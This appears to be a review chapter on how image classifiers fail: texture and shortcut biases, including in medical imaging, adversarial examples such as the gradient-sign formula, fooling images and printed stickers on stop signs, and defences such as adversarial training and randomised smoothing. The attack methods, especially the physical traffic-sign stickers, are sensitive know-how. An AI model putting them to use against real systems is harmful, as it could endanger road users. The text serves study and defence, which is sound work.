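### Do classifiers prefer texture to shape?

Texture could also be a shortcut. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports tests on 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, the figure was 22.1%.

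Texture predicts the label well in ImageNet, so a network can do well by learning it. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most shapes, still had the right label among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training images in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time and was more accurate under most kinds of image distortion.

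Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test was unfair. The misleading texture covered the background as well as the object, and it often included bits of outline. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed shapes. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They weakened texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping the edges, and shape by cutting the picture into square tiles and shuffling them. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

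| Viewer | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when small tiles of the image were shuffled, which leaves the texture within each tile intact. A network that relied mainly on texture should have kept most of its accuracy, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 depends on local shape, such as an ear or a wheel. The comparison between smoothing and shuffling is imperfect, because smoothing removes only about half of the texture by their measure, while shuffling adds artificial edges that could themselves reduce accuracy.

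*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found that people often disagreed about which textures the original pictures contained. In a new test with clearer images, ResNet-50's texture bias was 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures. Large pretrained models were biased toward shape. However, the new test shows shape and texture in separate images, so it measures how well a network can use each cue, not which one it relies on when they conflict.

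The original finding still holds for pictures in which texture and shape conflict, but it no longer supports the broad claim that convolutional networks rely on texture in ordinary photographs. The basic ResNet-50 still differs greatly from people, but better training removes much of the difference. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images more on texture, as one would expect if training rewards whichever cue predicts the label. Shape isn't always the right cue, since colour can be a real sign of disease.

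### Do large pretrained medical models still use shortcuts?

Many newer medical systems start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned from a broad collection of images. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that these models still use shortcuts. *RoentMod* (2025) introduced a program that adds signs of a chosen disease to a healthy chest X-ray. When the program added signs of one disease, every classifier tested also changed its scores for unrelated diseases. A foundation model called Ark+ did this least, but an added lung mass still raised its scores for all the other findings.

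These results may overstate the problem. Some diseases do occur together, and the editing program may have changed more than intended. Both foundation models tended to predict fluid in the lungs whichever disease the program had added, which could be a side effect of the editing.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that a large model that handles both images and text relied heavily on "wiring" to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. This wiring included pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors, which, like chest tubes, show that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

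Other cues are invisible to doctors. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work in which classifiers for Alzheimer's disease used signs of a patient's sex and race in brain scans. But a network can contain information about a scanner or a patient's race without using it for the diagnosis. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends controlled tests, such as comparing images of the same tissue from different scanners.

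### Does removing a known shortcut help?

Removing the cue often helps, especially when the cue is easy to separate from the object. In Winkler and colleagues' study, cropping out the ink reduced false alarms from 58 to 3. Cropping is less effective when the cue is spread across the image, as with the features of an X-ray that reveal which hospital took it.

Engineers can also change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. In Zech and colleagues' balanced set, the hospital no longer predicted the label, and the classifier trained on that set did about equally well inside and outside the training hospitals. Janizek told Physics World that better data had made a large difference to the COVID-19 classifiers, while new network designs had made little. Janizek and DeGrave recommend that each hospital in a study supply images of patients with and without the disease.

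Another method is to weaken many cues at once, which doesn't require knowing which ones are shortcuts. Carter and colleagues randomly blanked out a fifth of the pixels in each image, both in training and in use. One network's accuracy on corrupted images rose from 69.4% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 92.5% to 91.0%.

Removing a shortcut can lower a classifier's score on the usual test. In the cow and camel example, a classifier that used only shape would score 90% instead of 95%, although it would do far better in a new place. A buyer who compared only the test scores would choose the classifier that relies on the shortcut.

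Some cues that look like shortcuts also contain useful information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that removing every trace of the scanner or hospital does not always help, because the scanner and hospital can be related to how ill the patients are. At Mount Sinai, for example, doctors ordered portable X-rays for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. A portable X-ray there is therefore evidence that a patient is unstable, but it may mean something different at a hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone.

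## How can an invisible change to an image alter its label?

A shortcut such as ink beside a mole misleads a classifier by accident, but a person can also deliberately search for a change that will mislead it, and that change may be too faint to see. Anyone who knows a classifier's weights can calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the score of a wrong label. Each adjustment has almost no effect alone, but a small colour photograph has over 100,000 pixel values, and adjusting them all at once can change the label.

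### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. For an image x and a wrong label l, this is the smallest r such that the classifier gives x + r the label l and every pixel value in x + r stays within its normal range. Finding the exact r is hard, so they approximated it with an optimisation procedure.

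"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reports invisible changes that altered the label of every image tested, on several different networks. AlexNet, an influential ImageNet classifier from 2012, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", although they looked the same as the originals. The typical pixel value changed by 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

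Random changes are far less harmful. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits, yet about half of the labels were still correct. A calculated change about a sixteenth as strong made every label wrong. A test that adds random noise to images will therefore not reveal this weakness.

### The gradient-sign formula

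Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster way to calculate a harmful change. During training, a program works out how quickly the loss L rises or falls as each weight changes. The same calculation works for pixels. It gives a list of numbers g₁ to gₙ, called the gradient and written ∇L, with one number for each pixel value. If the pixel values change by small amounts η₁ to ηₙ, the new loss is approximately

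L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Suppose no pixel value may change by more than ε. Each product gᵢηᵢ is then largest if ηᵢ is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where gᵢ is negative. Making that choice for every pixel value gives the formula

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

which raises the loss by about ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

A simple classifier shows how large this sum can get. Let its raw score for "dog" be a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values in a 224 by 224 colour image, with every weight either 0.001 or −0.001. Let ε be 4/255, or four brightness steps. If each pixel value moves in the direction that raises the score, the total change is

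150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.36

Now suppose a coin flip decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by the same 4/255. Most of the effects cancel out, and the typical change depends on the square root of the number of pixel values:

√150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.006

The calculated change moves the score 388 times as far as the random one, although both alter every pixel value by the same amount. In the earlier softmax example, the raw scores were 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". Adding 0.006 to the "dog" score, the effect of the random change, lowers the confidence in "cat" from 0.867 to 0.866. Adding 2.36, the effect of the calculated change, makes "dog" the predicted label, with a confidence of 0.58.

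The formula gives the exact worst case for a classifier that is just a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel value could change by a quarter of the full range. That change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. The formula also works on neural networks, though they are not simple sums. One digit network got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that a single use of the formula on ImageNet gives error rates of about 63% to 69%, whether ε is 2 brightness steps or 32.

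Later methods take many small steps instead of one and do more damage. Newer networks still have this weakness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes vision models as vulnerable to small changes and reports tests in which an ordinary ResNet kept almost none of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 when ε was 8/255.

### Why one altered image can fool several classifiers

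The formula requires the classifier's weights, which most companies keep secret. But an image altered to fool one classifier often fools others, an effect researchers call transfer.

To test whether changes that cause errors in one network also cause errors in another, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. They altered test images until the first network got all of them wrong, then gave them to the second. The second network got only 5.9% wrong, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. When they made the same changes about 60% stronger, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while equally strong random noise still produced an error rate of only 2.7%. Changes made for one network can therefore cause errors in another that shares none of its training images, but they may cause few errors when they are as small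 as possible.

Different classifiers also tend to choose the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave the same images to a much simpler classifier. When both were wrong, the two agreed on the label 84.6% of the time. The researchers suggest that classifiers trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change that works against one often works against another. Combining classifiers did not help much. A group of twelve networks still had an error rate of 87.9% on images designed to fool only one of them.

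### Confident labels for images of nothing

Unlike an adversarial example, which still shows a recognisable object, a fooling image doesn't seem to show anything, yet a classifier labels it with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made such images with a program that started from random pictures and repeatedly altered them. The program kept a new picture whenever AlexNet gave it a higher confidence for some label than it had given any earlier picture for that label.

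One version of the program drew regular patterns, such as stripes and repeated shapes. After 5,000 rounds, the median confidence across ImageNet's 1,000 labels was 88.1%, about the same as for real photographs. Another version altered each pixel separately, so its pictures looked like television static. Their median confidence was only 21.6% after 20,000 rounds, but confidence still reached 99% or more for 45 labels.

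Once people knew the label, they could see a hint of the object in many of the patterned images. The "baseball" image, for example, had red stitching on a white background. Some patterns repeated the same element many times, and removing the extra copies usually lowered the network's confidence slightly. This suggests that the network added up evidence from small parts whether or not they formed a whole object, which fits later evidence that basic networks depend on local shape.

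Nguyen and colleagues explain fooling images by how a classifier divides up all possible images. The classifier must give every image some label, but real photographs are only a tiny fraction of possible images. The region a network labels "starfish" can therefore be far larger than the part containing photographs of starfish, and an image deep inside that region can receive a high confidence score without resembling any of those photographs.

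The softmax formula, which forces the scores to add up to 1, only partly explains why a classifier can be confident about a meaningless image. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a network trained to recognize digits, and the network gave some digit a confidence above 0.5 in 98% of cases. When they replaced softmax with a separate score for each digit, so that all ten scores could be low, this still happened in 68% of cases.

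Nguyen and colleagues also added a "fooling image" label and retrained the network. For ImageNet, the median confidence that new patterned images could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also labelled 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from a similar drawing program as fooling images, so it had partly learned to spot the program's style. For handwritten digits, fifteen rounds of retraining made no difference.

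### Two explanations

Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare, tiny pockets scattered among normal images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like weighted sums. Engineers build networks this way to make them easier to train, but many small effects can then add up, as in the "dog" example. If this explanation is right, the direction of the change is what matters, and a large range of changes in roughly that direction should alter the label. When they changed an image of a digit by steadily increasing amounts in the gradient-sign direction, the wrong labels persisted over a wide range.

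*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) ran a stricter test of the idea that networks are linear near an image. Along a straight path from one image to another, the output of most modern networks consists of many straight segments joined at corners. If the idea were exactly true, the original image and the altered version would lie on the same segment. They didn't, and there were more corners in the gradient-sign direction than in random directions. This rules out exact linearity, but the networks could still be approximately linear, because a line with many slight bends can climb steadily.

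The linear argument also doesn't explain why a network responds to these faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the patterns do help to predict the label. They define a feature as any number that a program can compute from an image, such as a score for how furry it looks. Suppose there are two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f that averages zero across images. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) over images x is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after someone makes the most harmful small change to each image. Training rewards useful features even when they aren't robust.

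To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels looked wrong to people:

1. They took each training image and picked a new label at random.
2. They altered the image very slightly, until an ordinary classifier gave it the new label.
3. They stored the altered image under the new label, so that a picture of a dog might now count as a "cat".
4. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

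If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new classifier should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10. It scored 63.3%.

One possible objection is that the alterations may have added faint traces of features that people use too, such as the outline of a cat. A second version of the experiment deals with this by always replacing one label with the same other label, so that every dog becomes, say, a "cat". A classifier that learned from the visible dogs would then label real dogs as cats and do worse than guessing. It still did well, both on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced version of ImageNet:

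| Training images and labels | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each label always replaced by the same other label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

This is strong evidence that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't use but that predict the label. It also helps to explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since networks trained on similar photographs will find similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested five network designs, and those that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by another network's adversarial examples.

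These patterns resemble shortcuts in that a classifier learns them only because they predict the label. However, the test photographs came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiment didn't test whether the patterns would still predict labels at a new hospital or camera site.

Not all adversarial examples use predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't, and that a new classifier learns nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. The two main explanations are compatible. Near-linear behaviour explains how many tiny changes can add up, and predictive patterns explain why certain changes work on many networks.

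### Do the same changes affect people?

If photographs contain these patterns, people might be slightly sensitive to them too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The changes to the pictures were visible, at 32 brightness steps in most tests and 40 in one, but people who had time to look generally still saw the same object.

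Any change that makes a picture worse could cause more errors, so as a control, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. This keeps the pattern equally strong but removes its effect on neural networks. Most people made more errors with the original pattern than with the flipped one (22 of 35 people for pictures of cats and dogs). In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered to make a network label it "dog". They chose the label that the change was meant to produce more often than they would by chance.

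Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, each altered towards a different label, and chose which looked more like a cat, for instance. With changes of only two brightness steps, they chose the version the networks favoured 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A neural network that had not been used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time.

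Studies disagree about how well people can predict a classifier's labels for more obviously altered images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can often guess the label, including for printed objects and images that look like static. A reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reported that the agreement is weak and falls almost to chance when experimenters control which images and answers they offer. People may guess correctly just because one of the available labels fits the colours in the picture.

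These changes probably do affect people, but only very slightly. The effect appears only when people have almost no time, or when the object in the picture doesn't determine the answer. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made few errors when they only had to label one altered picture, even with changes of 16 brightness steps. People would therefore still not make the machine's error.

### Printed objects and stickers

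A change of a few brightness steps may be lost in printing, or may stop working when the object is photographed from a different angle or in different light. Early adversarial examples often failed after a slight rotation. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) solved this by searching for a surface pattern that worked on average over many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions. They then 3D-printed a turtle with this kind of pattern and took 100 photographs of it. Inception-v3 labelled it a rifle in 82 of them, gave it another wrong label in 16, and labelled it a turtle in 2. A baseball made the same way was labelled "espresso" in 59 photographs and correctly labelled in 10. The classifier correctly labelled unaltered prints of both objects every time.

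These patterns are stronger than those in digital images, because a change that has to work from many angles usually needs to be larger. Other demonstrations don't try to hide the change. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes a printed sticker that can go anywhere in a scene. When the researchers put one on a table, a classifier labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. People can see the sticker but would not mistake the rest of the scene for a toaster.

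Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers that looked like vandalism on a real stop sign. A classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in all of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. However, the researchers had trained this classifier themselves and knew its weights, and they gave it images already cropped to the sign, whereas a car first has to find the sign in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that object detectors, which both locate and classify objects, still recognised altered signs. Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had since extended their method to one detector, YOLO.

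### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether these results apply to cars that people can buy. They tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the US, with stickers meant to stop a car from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. The cars' own software was secret, so the researchers designed the stickers using three published methods and publicly available networks.

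The stickers had no effect in any of three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker design. They worked every time in the other two, which involved the same car and the stop sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested transfer between research networks.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs may be one reason. Three of the four car models kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after the researchers had hidden it, and dropped it only after driving past its location. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach. Suppose the car takes ten independent looks at the sign and the sticker works on each look with a probability of 90%. The chance that it works on all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The same memory makes a fake sign more effective,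 because the fake only has to work once. A fake that works on 10% of looks would succeed at least once in ten with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real looks are not independent, since consecutive video frames are very similar, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

Memory doesn't explain the road results well, though. The one car without memory resisted every sticker, and the car that failed twice had it. A simpler explanation is that the stickers did not transfer to most of the cars' networks.

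The tests were also limited because the cars drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, the researchers had to recreate the published methods from their descriptions, and they did not test the cars with fake signs. An earlier study, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. Altered signs can therefore fool some commercial systems on the road, but a sign's high success rate against a research classifier is poor evidence that it will fool a particular car.

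## Can classifiers be protected against manipulated images?

Engineers can make a classifier much harder to fool, but not immune. Even the most robust ImageNet classifier on a leading public ranking gets more than a third of images wrong when someone manipulates them within a narrow limit. Robust classifiers also tend to make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unmanipulated images.

### Adversarial training

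Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the worst version of each training image, not on the image as it is. Let x be an image, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss, and δ a change that moves no pixel value by more than ε. The aim is then

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of the field, credits this formulation to Madry and colleagues.

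In the earlier cat example, the confidence of 0.867 in "cat" gives a loss of 0.14. Changing every pixel value by four brightness steps could raise the raw score for "dog" from 2 to 4.36, which would increase the loss to 0.90. Ordinary training uses the lower loss, so this picture has little further effect on the weights. Adversarial training uses the higher loss and keeps adjusting the weights until many faint changes together no longer change the label.

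Nobody can calculate the exact maximum for a large neural network, so the training program approximates it. It changes each image in a few small steps that raise the loss, keeping every pixel value within ε of its original, and then updates the weights using the altered image. With three such steps, training takes about four times as much computation as usual.

More computation alone may not protect classifiers against manipulated images. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) notes that adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on manipulated CIFAR-10 training images. On manipulated test images, the best result at the time was about 79%, with ε at 4/255 and no extra training data. Tramèr takes such results as evidence that a shortage of data, not of computing power, limits robustness.

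Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Some loss is to be expected because a robust classifier can't use the faint predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, which a small change to an image can reverse.

### Why a defence must face attacks designed for it

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly no matter how someone changes them within a set limit. Testers cannot try every possible change, so they run an attack that searches for harmful ones and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. Some of these images may have harmful changes that the attack failed to find, so a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

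Some defences block an attack without fixing the weakness it exploits. If a program rounds off pixel values before classifying an image, for example, an attacker may no longer be able to use the gradient to work out how to change the pixels. Changes that fool the classifier still exist, though, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can look for them in another way. Researchers call this kind of defence gradient masking.

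Croce and Hein created AutoAttack in 2020 to make such mistakes less likely. It runs four attacks in turn, one of which doesn't use gradients. According to Talluri, they re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than before in all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

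A standard test can still miss the weakness of a new kind of defence. Some researchers used image generators to clean up images before classification, and early tests suggested that this worked well. Later tests, which correctly calculated the gradient through the whole cleaning process and accounted for its randomness, showed that the defence was far less robust than it had appeared.

RobustBench also tests each classifier at one fixed size of change. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) compared 30 robust classifiers over a range of sizes, measured in several ways. At the usual limit on the change to each pixel value, AutoAttack did slightly better on average than their own larger set of attacks. But when they varied the limit, all ten ImageNet classifiers moved by at least two places in the ranking.

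Robustness to one kind of change also didn't carry over to others. One CIFAR-10 classifier was 66.5% accurate when an attacker could change every pixel value slightly. It was only 9.1% accurate when the attacker was instead limited by the total size of the changes, and so could change a few pixels a lot.

### What robustness costs

Papers on robust classifiers rarely report how well an ordinary classifier of the same design performs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 184 of the 186 models on RobustBench. Where no figure was available for the same design, it uses a closely related one. The table shows the results for ImageNet, where an attacker could change each pixel value by up to four brightness steps.

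| ImageNet classifiers | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks of matching design, average | 81.6% | – |
| 30 robust networks, average | 73.1% | 46.7% |
| Most robust single network | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The robust networks misclassify 26.9% of clean images on average, compared with 18.4% for the matching ordinary networks, a gap of 8.5 points. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 100 labels, the gap averaged 14.0 points for networks with an exact match.

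Whether robustness is worth this loss of accuracy depends on how often someone attacks. Suppose an ordinary classifier gets every manipulated image wrong, and a robust one gets 46.7% of them right but is 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unmanipulated images. The robust classifier then makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 15% of all images are manipulated, since 8.5 / (8.5 + 46.7) ≈ 0.15. This treats all errors as equally bad. If an attacker chooses the most harmful error available, robustness could be worthwhile at a much lower rate of attack. In a wildlife camera that nobody is trying to fool, a robust classifier would misidentify more animals with no benefit.

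Robust models lose less accuracy on clean images than they used to. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% on clean images, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. However, Bunzel took many of the accuracies for ordinary models from networks trained with older methods, so the gap between robust and ordinary models may be larger than it looks.

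### Randomised smoothing

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) notes that adversarial training gives no formal guarantee. A stronger attack may still succeed. Randomised smoothing does give a guarantee, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves the tightest one possible for it. The program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common label. The noise is much stronger than the manipulation, so a small manipulation can change the labels of only some copies.

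The guarantee measures a change by its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the share of copies that get the most common label, and p₂ the share that get the runner-up. No change shorter than

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the output. R is the certified radius. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

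Suppose σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose "cat" votes fastest if it started with 90%. For a change of length d, its share of "cat" votes falls to Φ(1.28 − d / 0.5), where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given point. At d = 0.32, "cat" still has 74% of the votes, and it loses its majority only at d = 0.64. The proof works for any network, however large.

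A radius of 0.64 is small for a whole image. An attacker could use all of it to change one pixel value by 163 brightness steps. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, it would change each value by less than half a step. The earlier example of a calculated change, with four steps per value, has a length of 388 × 4/255, or about 6.1, which is nearly ten times the certified radius.

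Larger radii need stronger noise or more lopsided votes, and accuracy suffers. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet:

| Certified radius | Correct and certified at this radius | Correct without a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A certified label can also be wrong, because the certificate only guarantees that the label will stay the same when the image changes within the radius. For example, a classifier can mislabel a cow on a beach and still have a certificate for that label. The certificate also doesn't cover stickers, rotations or new backgrounds, which usually change an image by far more than the radius.

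In practice, the program has to estimate the vote shares from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time and left a chance of up to 0.1% that a certificate was wrong. A label without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the program then gave no label for 12% of images because the vote was too close. Even an attacker who can't change the label could push the votes towards a tie, which may stop the system from giving one.

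Later versions remove the noise with a separate program before classifying each copy, so engineers can use an existing classifier. The guarantee still holds because the proof applies to the two programs together as one classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the cleaned copies can differ noticeably from the original image. They trained the classifier on the most harmful of these differences, which raised certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

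### Is it easier to detect manipulated images?

A system could instead try to recognise manipulated images and refuse to classify them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers and found ways to evade all of them.

Two of the detectors had learned from examples of manipulated images. One was a digit classifier with an extra label for such images, and the other was a separate network. They caught about 98% of manipulated digits made by an attacker who didn't know about them. Carlini and Wagner then treated the classifier and detector as a single program and searched for images that got a chosen wrong label and passed as normal. They succeeded every time, with changes just over 10% larger than before.

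The same detectors did poorly on CIFAR-10 photographs even when the attacker didn't know about them. To catch 70% of manipulated images, they had to reject 40% of normal ones. Attackers can also evade a detector without access to it by training a similar one and making images that fool it, because those images often fool the original detector too.

Tramèr proved that detection is closely tied to classification. Suppose that a detector, which either labels an image or rejects it, is robust at distance ε. This means that it labels the original image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2:

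1. If the detector accepts an image, use its label.
2. If the detector rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and use that label.

Suppose an attacker has altered an image by at most ε/2. The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original, which is within ε/2 of the altered image. The image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. Any image within that distance has the correct label if the detector accepts it, so the search gives the correct label.

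This classifier would be far too slow to use, because nobody knows an efficient way to search all the images within a given distance. But it would need no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to be the obstacle to building robust classifiers. A very robust detector would therefore be almost as surprising as a very robust classifier.

Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector, for instance, reportedly had 75% robust accuracy against changes of length 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against changes of length 1.45, where the best known result was 30%. The proof doesn't show that these reports were wrong, but most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

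Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem well. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255, twice the distance. The theorem doesn't extend to stickers, because the usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't behave like a distance. It also doesn't cover detecting unfamiliar images that nobody designed to evade the detector.

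### Do robust classifiers categorise images as people do?

A classifier can resist small changes to photographs and still classify other images differently than people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with images designed to make two robust classifiers disagree.

The researchers used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and eight labels, including "lion", "golden retriever" and "race car". For each pair of classifiers, a search program adjusted the input to an image generator until one classifier gave the image a high score for one label, such as "lion", and the other gave it a high score for a different label, such as "race car". They repeated each search at least eight times and kept the three images on which the classifiers disagreed most. With six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs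 of labels, this produced 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. The images contained object-like shapes, though some were hard to identify.

Sixty people then judged 168 images each, so every image received ten judgements. They chose between the two labels without a time limit and reported how certain they were. The researchers compared each choice with the predictions of the two classifiers used to make the image, and with the majority choice of the other nine people.

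The four classifiers predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than guessing. The majority choice among other people predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Ambiguous images don't explain the difference, because the classifiers still scored only 45.3% to 54.5% on images where all ten people agreed, and they did no better on choices that people had marked as certain. On a measure that also took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks weakly matched people, but the other two classifiers showed no clear match.

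These scores depend heavily on how the researchers selected the images. The two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers, so every human choice matched exactly one of them, and the average score of the four had to be about 50%. An individual classifier could have scored much higher. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose preferences followed one of the four, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. But four equally good classifiers would all have scored about 50%, however well they did on ordinary photographs.

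The result therefore shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. It also shows that a search can find many images that people agree on but a robust classifier confidently labels differently. It can't show how often such images occur in normal use.

Seventeen other robust classifiers give a fairer comparison because they weren't used to make or choose the images, so nothing forced their agreement with people towards 50%. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. However, the images had divided similar networks, so 67.3% probably understates how well robust classifiers match people on ordinary photographs. The 17 classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they didn't share an alternative way of categorising the images.

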